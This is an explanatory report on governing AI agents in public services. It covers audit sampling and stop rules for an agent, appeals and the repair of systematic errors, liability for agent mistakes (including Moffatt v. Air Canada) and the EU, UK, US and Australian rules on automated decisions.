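If a fault affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains none of them is (1 − *p*) to the *n*th power. An office that wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one needs a sample large enough to bring that figure down to 5 percent. That takes 299 cases for a fault that affects 1 percent of cases, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the share gives nearly the same answers. Even a fault rate of 0.1 percent would affect 200 people in 200,000 renewals.

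These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error, which the caseworkers in Los Angeles rarely did. If reviewers caught one error in five, the office would have to check about 1,500 cases instead of 299 to find the 1 percent fault. This is another reason for reviewers to form a view before they see the agent's answer.

Sampling small groups separately can greatly reduce the number of cases auditors must review. Suppose self-employed people make up 1 percent of claimants, and the agent gets a tenth of their renewals wrong. These errors affect 0.1 percent of all cases, so a general sample would need 2,995 cases to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A sample of self-employed people alone would need only 29, because the chance of finding no error in 29 cases is 0.9 to the 29th power, or just under 5 percent. A general sample of 299 would include about three self-employed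 people and would probably contain no error of this kind.

The office has to choose in advance which groups of cases to sample, based on features that might confuse the agent, such as irregular pay, handwritten letters, translated documents or a recent change of name. It also needs a general sample, because a fault may affect a group that nobody thought to list. When it calculates an overall error rate, it has to weight each group by its share of all cases, or the rare and difficult cases will make the agent look worse than it is.

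### When to stop

A stop rule sets out in advance which findings halt the agent, who halts it, and what happens to unfinished cases. Without one, a manager facing a backlog can keep finding reasons to delay a halt. Veterans Affairs closed its analyst's report about defective letters within a month without changing anything.

Some events should stop an agent the first time they happen, such as sending one claimant's medical records to another. Ordinary mistakes need a threshold. If an office accepts an error rate of 1 percent and checks 300 random cases a week, it should expect about three errors. If it stops the agent at eight errors in a week, the rule will stop a sound agent by chance about once every 20 months. If the true error rate rises to 3 percent, the rule has a 68 percent chance of stopping the agent in the first week and a 90 percent chance within two weeks. A threshold of five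 would react faster, but it would also stop a sound agent in almost one week out of five, and staff would soon stop taking the rule seriously.

The person who can stop the agent should not also be responsible for clearing the backlog, and should not need the supplier's consent. If a stop leaves hundreds of renewals half-finished while the usual deadlines run out, it will do claimants more harm than the fault. The office should move those cases to staff and, where the law allows, keep paying existing benefits until staff have dealt with the renewals.

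### Why appeals miss most errors

Some errors will get through, so the affected person needs a notice with enough detail to spot the mistake. For example, "We counted $1,900 a month from your job at the warehouse" lets a claimant see that the office has counted a job she no longer has, whereas "Your income is too high" doesn't help her much. The notice should go to her directly, in a language she reads, even if an agent acting for her also receives it.

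Few people appeal, even when notices are good. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of disability or long-term illness. Officials at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decide claims, usually after an assessment by a health professional. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Its figures therefore describe decisions by people, not AI.

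| | First decisions on a claim | Later reviews of an award |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Claimant asked DWP to reconsider | 20% | 12% |
| Claimant appealed | 7% | 4% |
| Tribunal overturned the decision at a hearing | 3% | 1% |
| Share of decisions heard by a tribunal that it overturned | 65% | 80% |

Neither the 65 percent nor the 3 percent is an error rate for all decisions. As with the UnitedHealth denials, the 65 percent reflects only people who appeal, who are not typical, and the 3 percent leaves out mistakes that never reached a hearing. Claimants must first ask DWP to reconsider, which took a median of about six weeks in April 2026, and only about a third of those who complete this step appeal. Some stop because they accept the decision, others because they are ill or have no one to help them. The tribunal may also hear evidence that the first official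 did not have.

The error rate among decisions that nobody appealed is unknown, but even a low rate would affect many people. If 5 percent of those roughly 3.35 million first decisions were wrong, about 167,000 people would have received a wrong decision, compared with about 108,000 whose decisions a tribunal overturned at a hearing. DWP would have corrected some of the 167,000 decisions when it reconsidered the cases.

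A successful appeal usually corrects only one decision, as happened with Robodebt. An office that uses an agent should therefore record why each appeal succeeded and search the log for similar cases.

Appeals protect people better if payments continue until the decision. In the United States, a household that asks for a hearing before a cut to its food assistance takes effect can generally keep the old amount until the case is decided or its current certification period ends, whichever comes first. If it loses, it has to repay the difference. Suppose 100 households appeal against a cut of $200 a month, wait three months, and 60 of them win. Continued payments save each of those 60 from having to manage on $600 less than it was due over the three months, but leave the other 40 owing the state $24,000 between them. The rule helps only people who read the notice in time, and fear of a debt may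 put some of them off.

### When AI multiplies appeals

A language model can read a refusal letter and draft an appeal in minutes, which could help many of the people who now give up. Tribunals could also receive more appeals than they can handle. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests enough to strain a public service. Their definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search. In nearly all their cases, people used a model to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

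A search with language models for possible cases in 12 countries produced 2,288 candidates, which a human reviewer checked. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that linked the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified, and officials pointed to AI in 58 of them.

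The study does not measure how common flooding is or prove that AI caused any of the surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Officials may also notice AI more easily in a long letter than in a short form. Growth in requests can also mislead. Requests for PIP reconsideration rose 10 percent in a year, but new claims rose 15 percent over the same period, and DWP does not mention AI.

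Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. If a tribunal that could decide 1,000 appeals a month started to receive 1,550, its backlog would grow by 6,600 in a year, and a new appellant would wait more than six months longer. People appealing obvious errors would wait as long as people whose appeals had no merit. Officials might also read less carefully, or reject similar-looking submissions in batches, as authorities in Germany and Japan have done with responses to public consultations.

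But many of the added claims may be valid. Long forms and legal language discourage people with good cases as well as those with bad ones. If 100,000 more PIP appeals reached a hearing and only 30 percent succeeded, less than half the present rate, they would still correct 30,000 decisions. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances in the German courts. If those chances stayed the same while cases rose by 55 percent, the number of people who won rose by the same percentage.

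Governments can respond fastest by making it harder to apply, for instance by charging fees. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, because they have worked in earlier surges, but to make access less equal. A £50 fee filters people by their money rather than the strength of their case. It might not stop a landlord disputing a tax bill, but it could stop someone whose benefits have just ended. Many countries also forbid fees for welfare applications, and fees don't limit the length of a submission, such as a 4,000-page letter.

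Verified digital identity would let an office limit requests per person without charging anyone, and structured forms would keep submissions short. Both take time to introduce, so Schmitz and colleagues want governments to find out now which services are most exposed.

Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the UK government's digital service, is more pessimistic. In *The end to governing in prose* (2026), he predicts that AI will "appeal by default" and that governments will respond by curtailing the right to appeal and charging for what remains. He would rather the state used the information it already holds to offer people what it thinks they are due, then asked them to correct any mistakes. This would reach people who never claim. But a fault repeated across many records would make the offer wrong for everyone affected, and people offered too little would have to notice the error themselves.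 Loosemore himself fears that rules simple enough for a machine would leave less room for individual circumstances.

An office can reduce the number of appeals without restricting anyone's rights. If one fault caused 400 of the 1,000 appeals in a queue, correcting all the affected cases at once avoids 400 hearings.

### Repairing cases nobody appealed

To repair a systematic error, an office has to find everyone affected, including those who never complained. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) reports on such an effort. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled on what counts as "social support" for people who need help to deal with others face to face, which entitled some claimants to more money. The error came from how officials had interpreted the law, not from software.

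DWP identified about 326,000 people who were most likely to benefit and began reviewing cases in that group in September 2021. It wrote to about 275,000 others, who were less likely to benefit, and invited them to ask for a review. Only about 4,800 did, fewer than 2%. It also checked about 31,000 cases in which the claimant was terminally ill or had died, without waiting for a request.

The same figures list about 220 payments, averaging around £5,900. About 6 in 1,000 of the reviewed cases led to a payment, so most of the 270,000 people who did not reply to the letter were probably owed nothing. But if the same rate held for them, roughly 1,600 missed out on money they were owed. That estimate is uncertain because the reviewed cases were not typical. It still suggests that an office should send letters only when it cannot work out from its own records who is owed money.

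Speed matters too. The first ruling on social support came in 2016, and the exercise ended in November 2025. In fewer than 100 further cases, DWP concluded that it owed money but could find nobody to pay.

With a good log, the office can recalculate every case that a faulty version of the agent handled and pay the difference without asking people to fill in a form. It should also cancel any debts the fault created, correct the data it has sent to other agencies, and contact people who gave up partway through an application.

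### One agent from trial to repair

Suppose a state food-assistance office renews benefits for 200,000 households every six months, or about 7,700 a week. Its AI agent reads documents, asks for missing ones and calculates each household's income. It can open only the file it is working on. It cannot end or reduce anyone's benefits, and a caseworker has to approve every reduction.

The agent now handles a tenth of the work, about 770 renewals a week, after a trial on past cases and a first stage of 500 renewals. Ms Ortiz, the head of quality, can stop the agent. She reports to the agency's director, not to the manager responsible for the backlog.

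| What triggers a stop | Who stops the agent | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to open a file or change a record outside its permissions | The database, automatically | All its work, until Ms Ortiz has investigated |
| In one day, five renewals that the agent reported as saved are missing from the case system | The supervisor on duty | All its work |
| Two errors have the same cause in a sample of 29 cases from one group | Ms Ortiz | Cases from that group |
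| A random sample of 300 cases contains eight or more errors in a week | Ms Ortiz | All its work |
| The supplier changes the model | The office's software, automatically | All its work, until the new version passes a trial on past cases |

Every week, reviewers check the 300 random cases and 29 cases from each of ten groups. At 15 minutes a case, this takes about four full-time staff. This sample covers most of the agent's work at this stage, but would cover less than 8 percent if the agent handled every renewal.

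Five weeks into this stage, a large warehouse closes. The workers' final pay stubs look like ordinary ones, so the agent counts the lost wages as continuing income and calculates benefits that are too low. People who have recently lost a job make up 5 percent of renewals, and the agent gets a fifth of these cases wrong, which is 1 percent of all its cases. The caseworkers approve the reductions because the pay stubs are genuine.

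The random sample contains about three of these errors, well below the threshold of eight. But the sample of 29 from one of the ten groups, people who have recently lost a job, contains about six. The same day, Ms Ortiz stops the agent from handling such cases, and staff take over the 38 or so that arrive each week. They use the log to find every such renewal since the warehouse closed, and discover that eight households are due to receive too little. The office corrects their benefits before the next payment and writes to tell them what happened.

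If the office had given the agent all 200,000 renewals and waited for complaints, the same fault could have affected 2,000 households in six months. About 140 of those households would have appealed, if they appealed at the same rate as people do against first decisions on PIP.

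## Who answers for the harm

If the warehouse fault had cut food assistance for 2,000 households, the office could have blamed the company that sold it the agent. That company could have blamed the model, and both could have blamed the caseworkers who approved the cuts. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls this the "many hands problem".

### Cause, blame, liability and repair

Someone causes a harm if it would not have happened without their actions. They are to blame if they could and should have acted differently. They are legally liable if a court or regulator can make them pay. They have a duty to repair if they must put things right, whether or not they were at fault.

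Suppose Mr Reed lost his job at the warehouse. A developer had trained the language model and warned in its documentation that the model often mistakes a final pay stub for a regular one. A software vendor built an agent on the model but left the warning out of its manual. The benefits office skipped the trial on past cases and gave reviewers two minutes per case. The agent mistook Mr Reed's final pay stub for a regular one and proposed cutting his food assistance by $200 a month. Ms Lowe, a caseworker, approved the cut. Mr Reed had lost $1,000 by the time an adviser at a food bank spotted the mistake five months later.

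All four helped cause the loss, but they are not equally to blame. The vendor had the warning and did not pass it on, and the office could have found the fault by running a trial. The developer at least disclosed the weakness. Ms Lowe missed it, but few people would have caught it in two minutes.

Legal liability is harder to predict. US states are often immune from claims for damages, and Mr Reed has no contract with the vendor or the developer. The duty to repair is the clearest of the four. The office owes him the $1,000 because he was entitled to it all along, and federal rules generally require states to restore up to 12 months of food assistance that people lost through the agency's error. The office can argue with the vendor later about who should pay.

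### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer generally has to pay for harm its staff negligently cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. One proposal is to hold an organization responsible for the AI agents it deploys in the same way. The organization chose to use the agent, saves money by using it and holds the records, and it is often the only party the affected person knows.

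The best-known ruling on this point concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Under the policy on the page it linked to, passengers could not claim after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

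In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

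The ruling has limited authority. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and Hedley (2024) called its analysis rather superficial in a message to fellow legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may well have selected from prewritten replies. How it worked matters little to the result, because Rivers applied the same rule to a chatbot as to an ordinary web page.

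The ruling also gives less protection than the rule for employees. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. The claim also depended on Moffatt having read the wrong answer and relied on it. New York's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they did not have to accept housing vouchers. If a landlord had turned a tenant away because of that answer, the tenant would not have seen it, so could not easily have brought the same kind of claim.

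Kolt looks for guidance in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, but does not claim that it applies directly to software. One of its rules would work badly for AI agents, because a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) is more likely to be liable the more control they have over the agent. An office could then reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less. Kolt would instead ask who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In Mr Reed's case, that points to the office, the vendor and the developer rather than Ms Lowe, who could not change the agent or easily pay.

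Another, more useful rule of agency law makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, which would cover the office's decision to skip the trial. However, the law limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. An office could foresee that an untested agent would misread some documents, even if it could argue that nobody foresaw this particular mistake with pay stubs.

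Treating agents like employees is awkward when the person harmed is also the user. Ms Smith asked a consumer agent to renew her Medicaid, so she would be its principal and would bear the loss from its false report. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of this debate, cites a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to identify the principal by involvement, supervision and direct control. Ms Smith could start and stop the agent, but only its maker could change how it reported its work. The maker is also the better candidate under Kolt's test. According to the survey, these proposals rely heavily on common law, the legal tradition of England and its former colonies, and leave out civil-law countries such as the Netherlands.

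### Vendors, developers and compensation funds

A vendor can see the same fault at dozens of clients, while each client sees only its own cases. If only the clients are liable, the vendor has less reason to look for the fault. *Mobley v. Workday* may establish that US vendors can be liable for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), now law, requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deploying body in discrimination cases. The law counts vendors as developers, but does not make them liable if a client used the system in a way they had not intended or advertised.

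The law also voids contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discrimination. Without this ban, a large vendor could force a small landlord to accept such terms. But dividing the fault can leave the affected person with less than the full award. Suppose a court awards a tenant $10,000 and finds the vendor 60 percent at fault. If the vendor is bankrupt, and no other law makes the landlord cover the vendor's share, the tenant gets $4,000. This part of the law would not help Mr Reed, because his loss resulted from an ordinary mistake, not discrimination.

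Developers can best correct a fault in the model itself, since one change can protect people in thousands of offices. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised product liability directive that treats software as a product. Injured people will have to prove that a defect caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient injured by a defective triage tool could therefore claim, while a person in Mr Reed's position could not.

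A defect in a general-purpose model is also hard to define. A model that misreads one pay stub in a hundred may be excellent for drafting letters but unacceptable for deciding whether to cut someone's benefits. Kolt considers holding agents built for a particular field to a higher standard, as the law does with specialists, but warns that companies such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid building them and leave the work to smaller firms with fewer resources for safety.

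Under all of these proposals, the affected person has to wait while others argue about fault. An insurer or a compensation fund could pay first and recover the money later, as Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau does for people hit by uninsured drivers. In the earlier example, agents harmed 1,200 people in 200,000 renewals. If 1,188 of them lost $200 each and the other 12 owed a total of $79,000 in hospital bills, a levy of about $1.60 per renewal would cover these losses.

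A flat levy would charge careful and careless offices the same amount, which gives them less reason to prevent errors. Higher premiums for offices with more claims would restore some of that incentive, but could also encourage them to hide mistakes. A fund also cannot pay people who do not know that they lost anything, and money does not replace a job or a right to stay in a country. Funds therefore work best for benefits and medical bills, where the loss is easy to calculate and the office can find the people affected from its own records.

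### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, public benefits, and asylum and migration. Suppliers will have to manage risks and keep technical records, and organisations that use the systems will have to arrange human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed the duties partly because companies still lacked the technical standards and guidance needed to comply.

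The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system affects a decision about them. That right is outside the postponed sections but depends on the definition of high risk in them, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where the law allows such decisions, the people affected can generally give their side, contest the result and demand that a person step in. The July amendment did not change the GDPR, though the European Commission had separately proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. Because the article covers only decisions made by software alone, an organization can avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The Amsterdam court limited this tactic when it treated Uber's reviews as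 little more than symbolic.

Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them object, reach a human and contest the result. Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that the stricter limits now cover only decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A disability claim would usually involve such data, but a job application often would not. Neither version of the rule clearly helps Mr Haile, because a caseworker formally refused his asylum claim.

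### American and Australian rules

In April 2025 a memo from the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies must test and monitor these systems and offer human review and appeal where appropriate, but they can waive individual requirements. The memo covers agencies such as Veterans Affairs and the one that runs Medicare, but it does not directly bind states, landlords or private employers. People affected by these systems generally cannot sue to enforce the memo.

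Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new version drops the risk management and impact assessment requirements. From 1 January 2027, organisations must give notice when software they use materially influences an important decision. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the software's role within 30 days. The affected person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, authority and the original evidence, and must not simply accept the output. These requirements resemble the conditions described earlier.

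Opponents have challenged Colorado's rules in court and in Washington. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that, in a case brought by the AI company xAI, a federal court had ordered the state not to enforce the 2024 law or its replacement until the court ruled on a request for an injunction. Sequeira (2026) reported in July, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, that a federal proposal also singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the new law to take effect on 1 January, the same day as California's rules.

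California's rules cover jobs, housing, lending, education and health care. Companies must give notice before they use the software, explain its decisions on request, and usually offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person. The rules bind only businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, so they leave out public agencies and many small landlords. They also apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. An employer whose recruiters properly consider a model's rating would probably fall outside California's rules, but within Colorado's law if the rating affected the result.

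Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, three years after the royal commission on Robodebt recommended one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) states that a system needs express legal authority before it can make an administrative decision under legislation. In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on transparency, human oversight and review. Her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and larger businesses must describe their significant automated decisions in their privacy policies. A claimant can learn from such a policy that a system exists, but not whether it decided her case.

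### Who owes what in each field

The table covers the United States, including the Colorado and California rules that start in January.

| Field | Notice that software plays a part | Explanation | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Gap: California's rules leave out public agencies, and Colorado's law may not bind them | The agency, when it refuses or cuts a benefit | The state in SNAP, where civil servants certify cases; varies elsewhere | The agency, through a hearing |
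| Health care | In Colorado, providers and insurers mostly owe only a general notice | The insurer, when it refuses a claim | The vendors in WISeR and health plans in California, whose clinicians must decide denials | The insurer, then usually an outside reviewer |
| Employment | Employers in Colorado and larger ones in California | The same employers | The same employers, with exceptions | Gap: usually none, though an applicant can claim discrimination |
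| Private housing | Landlords in Colorado and larger ones in California | The same landlords; elsewhere, a landlord who relied on a screening report must name its supplier | The same landlords, with exceptions | Gap: usually none, though a tenant can dispute a record with the screening company |
| Immigration | Gap: no general duty | The government, though visa refusals may give little detail | Federal agencies, for high-impact AI | The immigration courts, for deportation; gap: usually none for a refused visa |

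Colorado's law lists public benefits among its subjects, but it defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado" without specifying whether that includes the state's own benefits office. The law also exempts technology for preventing fraud, so a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, might not be covered even if a private contractor ran it.

Private housing is one of the less protected fields. The EU's AI Act does not list private renting as high-risk, though a tenant's score might count as a credit score, which it does list. Even in Colorado, Ms Smith would probably get no explanation after leaving the landlord's chat, because the duty to explain begins with an unfavourable decision and the landlord never made one. Colorado's law also excludes chatbots that only provide information, if nobody intends them for important decisions and their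 terms of use forbid that use.

### The case against more rules

Businesses object to the cost and the timetable. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) gives the US Chamber of Commerce's position on Colorado's October draft rules. The final rules will appear shortly before they apply, and the state has not published a cost estimate. The Chamber wants at least a year to prepare. That is reasonable if companies have to write notices and train reviewers, but each month of delay leaves rejected applicants without an explanation.

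The Chamber also objects to requiring companies to name the sources of personal data, because a company may not know where its supplier's supplier got a record. It would accept naming categories such as "public records", but that would do little to help a tenant with another person's eviction on her file find out whom to ask for a correction. The Chamber's fallback, naming only the direct source, would at least lead her to the screening company.

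Under the draft, the state would presume that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a matching result. Crenshaw argues that this penalises accurate software and removes the incentive for human review, since a reviewer can agree with the output for independent reasons. But the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. An employer, for example, could record the reviewer's opinion before showing them the output. The presumption looks sensible given how readily the Los Angeles caseworkers followed a chatbot, regardless of its quality.

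The Chamber also asked to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria written by people, because such tools exercise no discretion. That exemption would cover rule-based systems like Robodebt, which was one of the most harmful systems in this field.

Critics on the other side fear that companies could meet their duties on paper alone. EPIC, a privacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let organizations that deploy AI "continue to avoid responsibility". The statute gives some grounds for this concern, because a link on a website can satisfy the duty to give notice and a company can refuse a human review that is not commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time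 job. Unless the attorney general draws on other staff, few companies will face an investigation.

### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law is enough can point to *Moffatt*, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's excuse without relying on an AI statute. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. US discrimination law also applied to Workday without new legislation, and Australian courts found Robodebt unlawful under ordinary law. General rules also avoid arguments about what counts as AI, and they apply to errors by human clerks as well as by AI agents.

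These cases support the view that courts can already decide who is liable, but they are weaker evidence that affected people can get a case to court. Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot had written and still waited 15 months for about C$650. Robodebt's victims received letters demanding money, yet the scheme ran for years. A job applicant whom the same model rejects at ten employers may have no letter or screenshot, and no reason to suspect that the rejections have a common cause.

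New rules on notices and records would therefore add more than new rules on liability. A job applicant can learn from a notice that a named product scored her, and Colorado's law lets her ask for its version number. The law also requires organisations that deploy such products to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show that they complied. With that information, lawyers could connect her case with others and rely on existing discrimination law. It would help Mr Reed less. He already has a right to a hearing and to his $1,000, but he needs the office to find its mistake before he has spent five months short of food.
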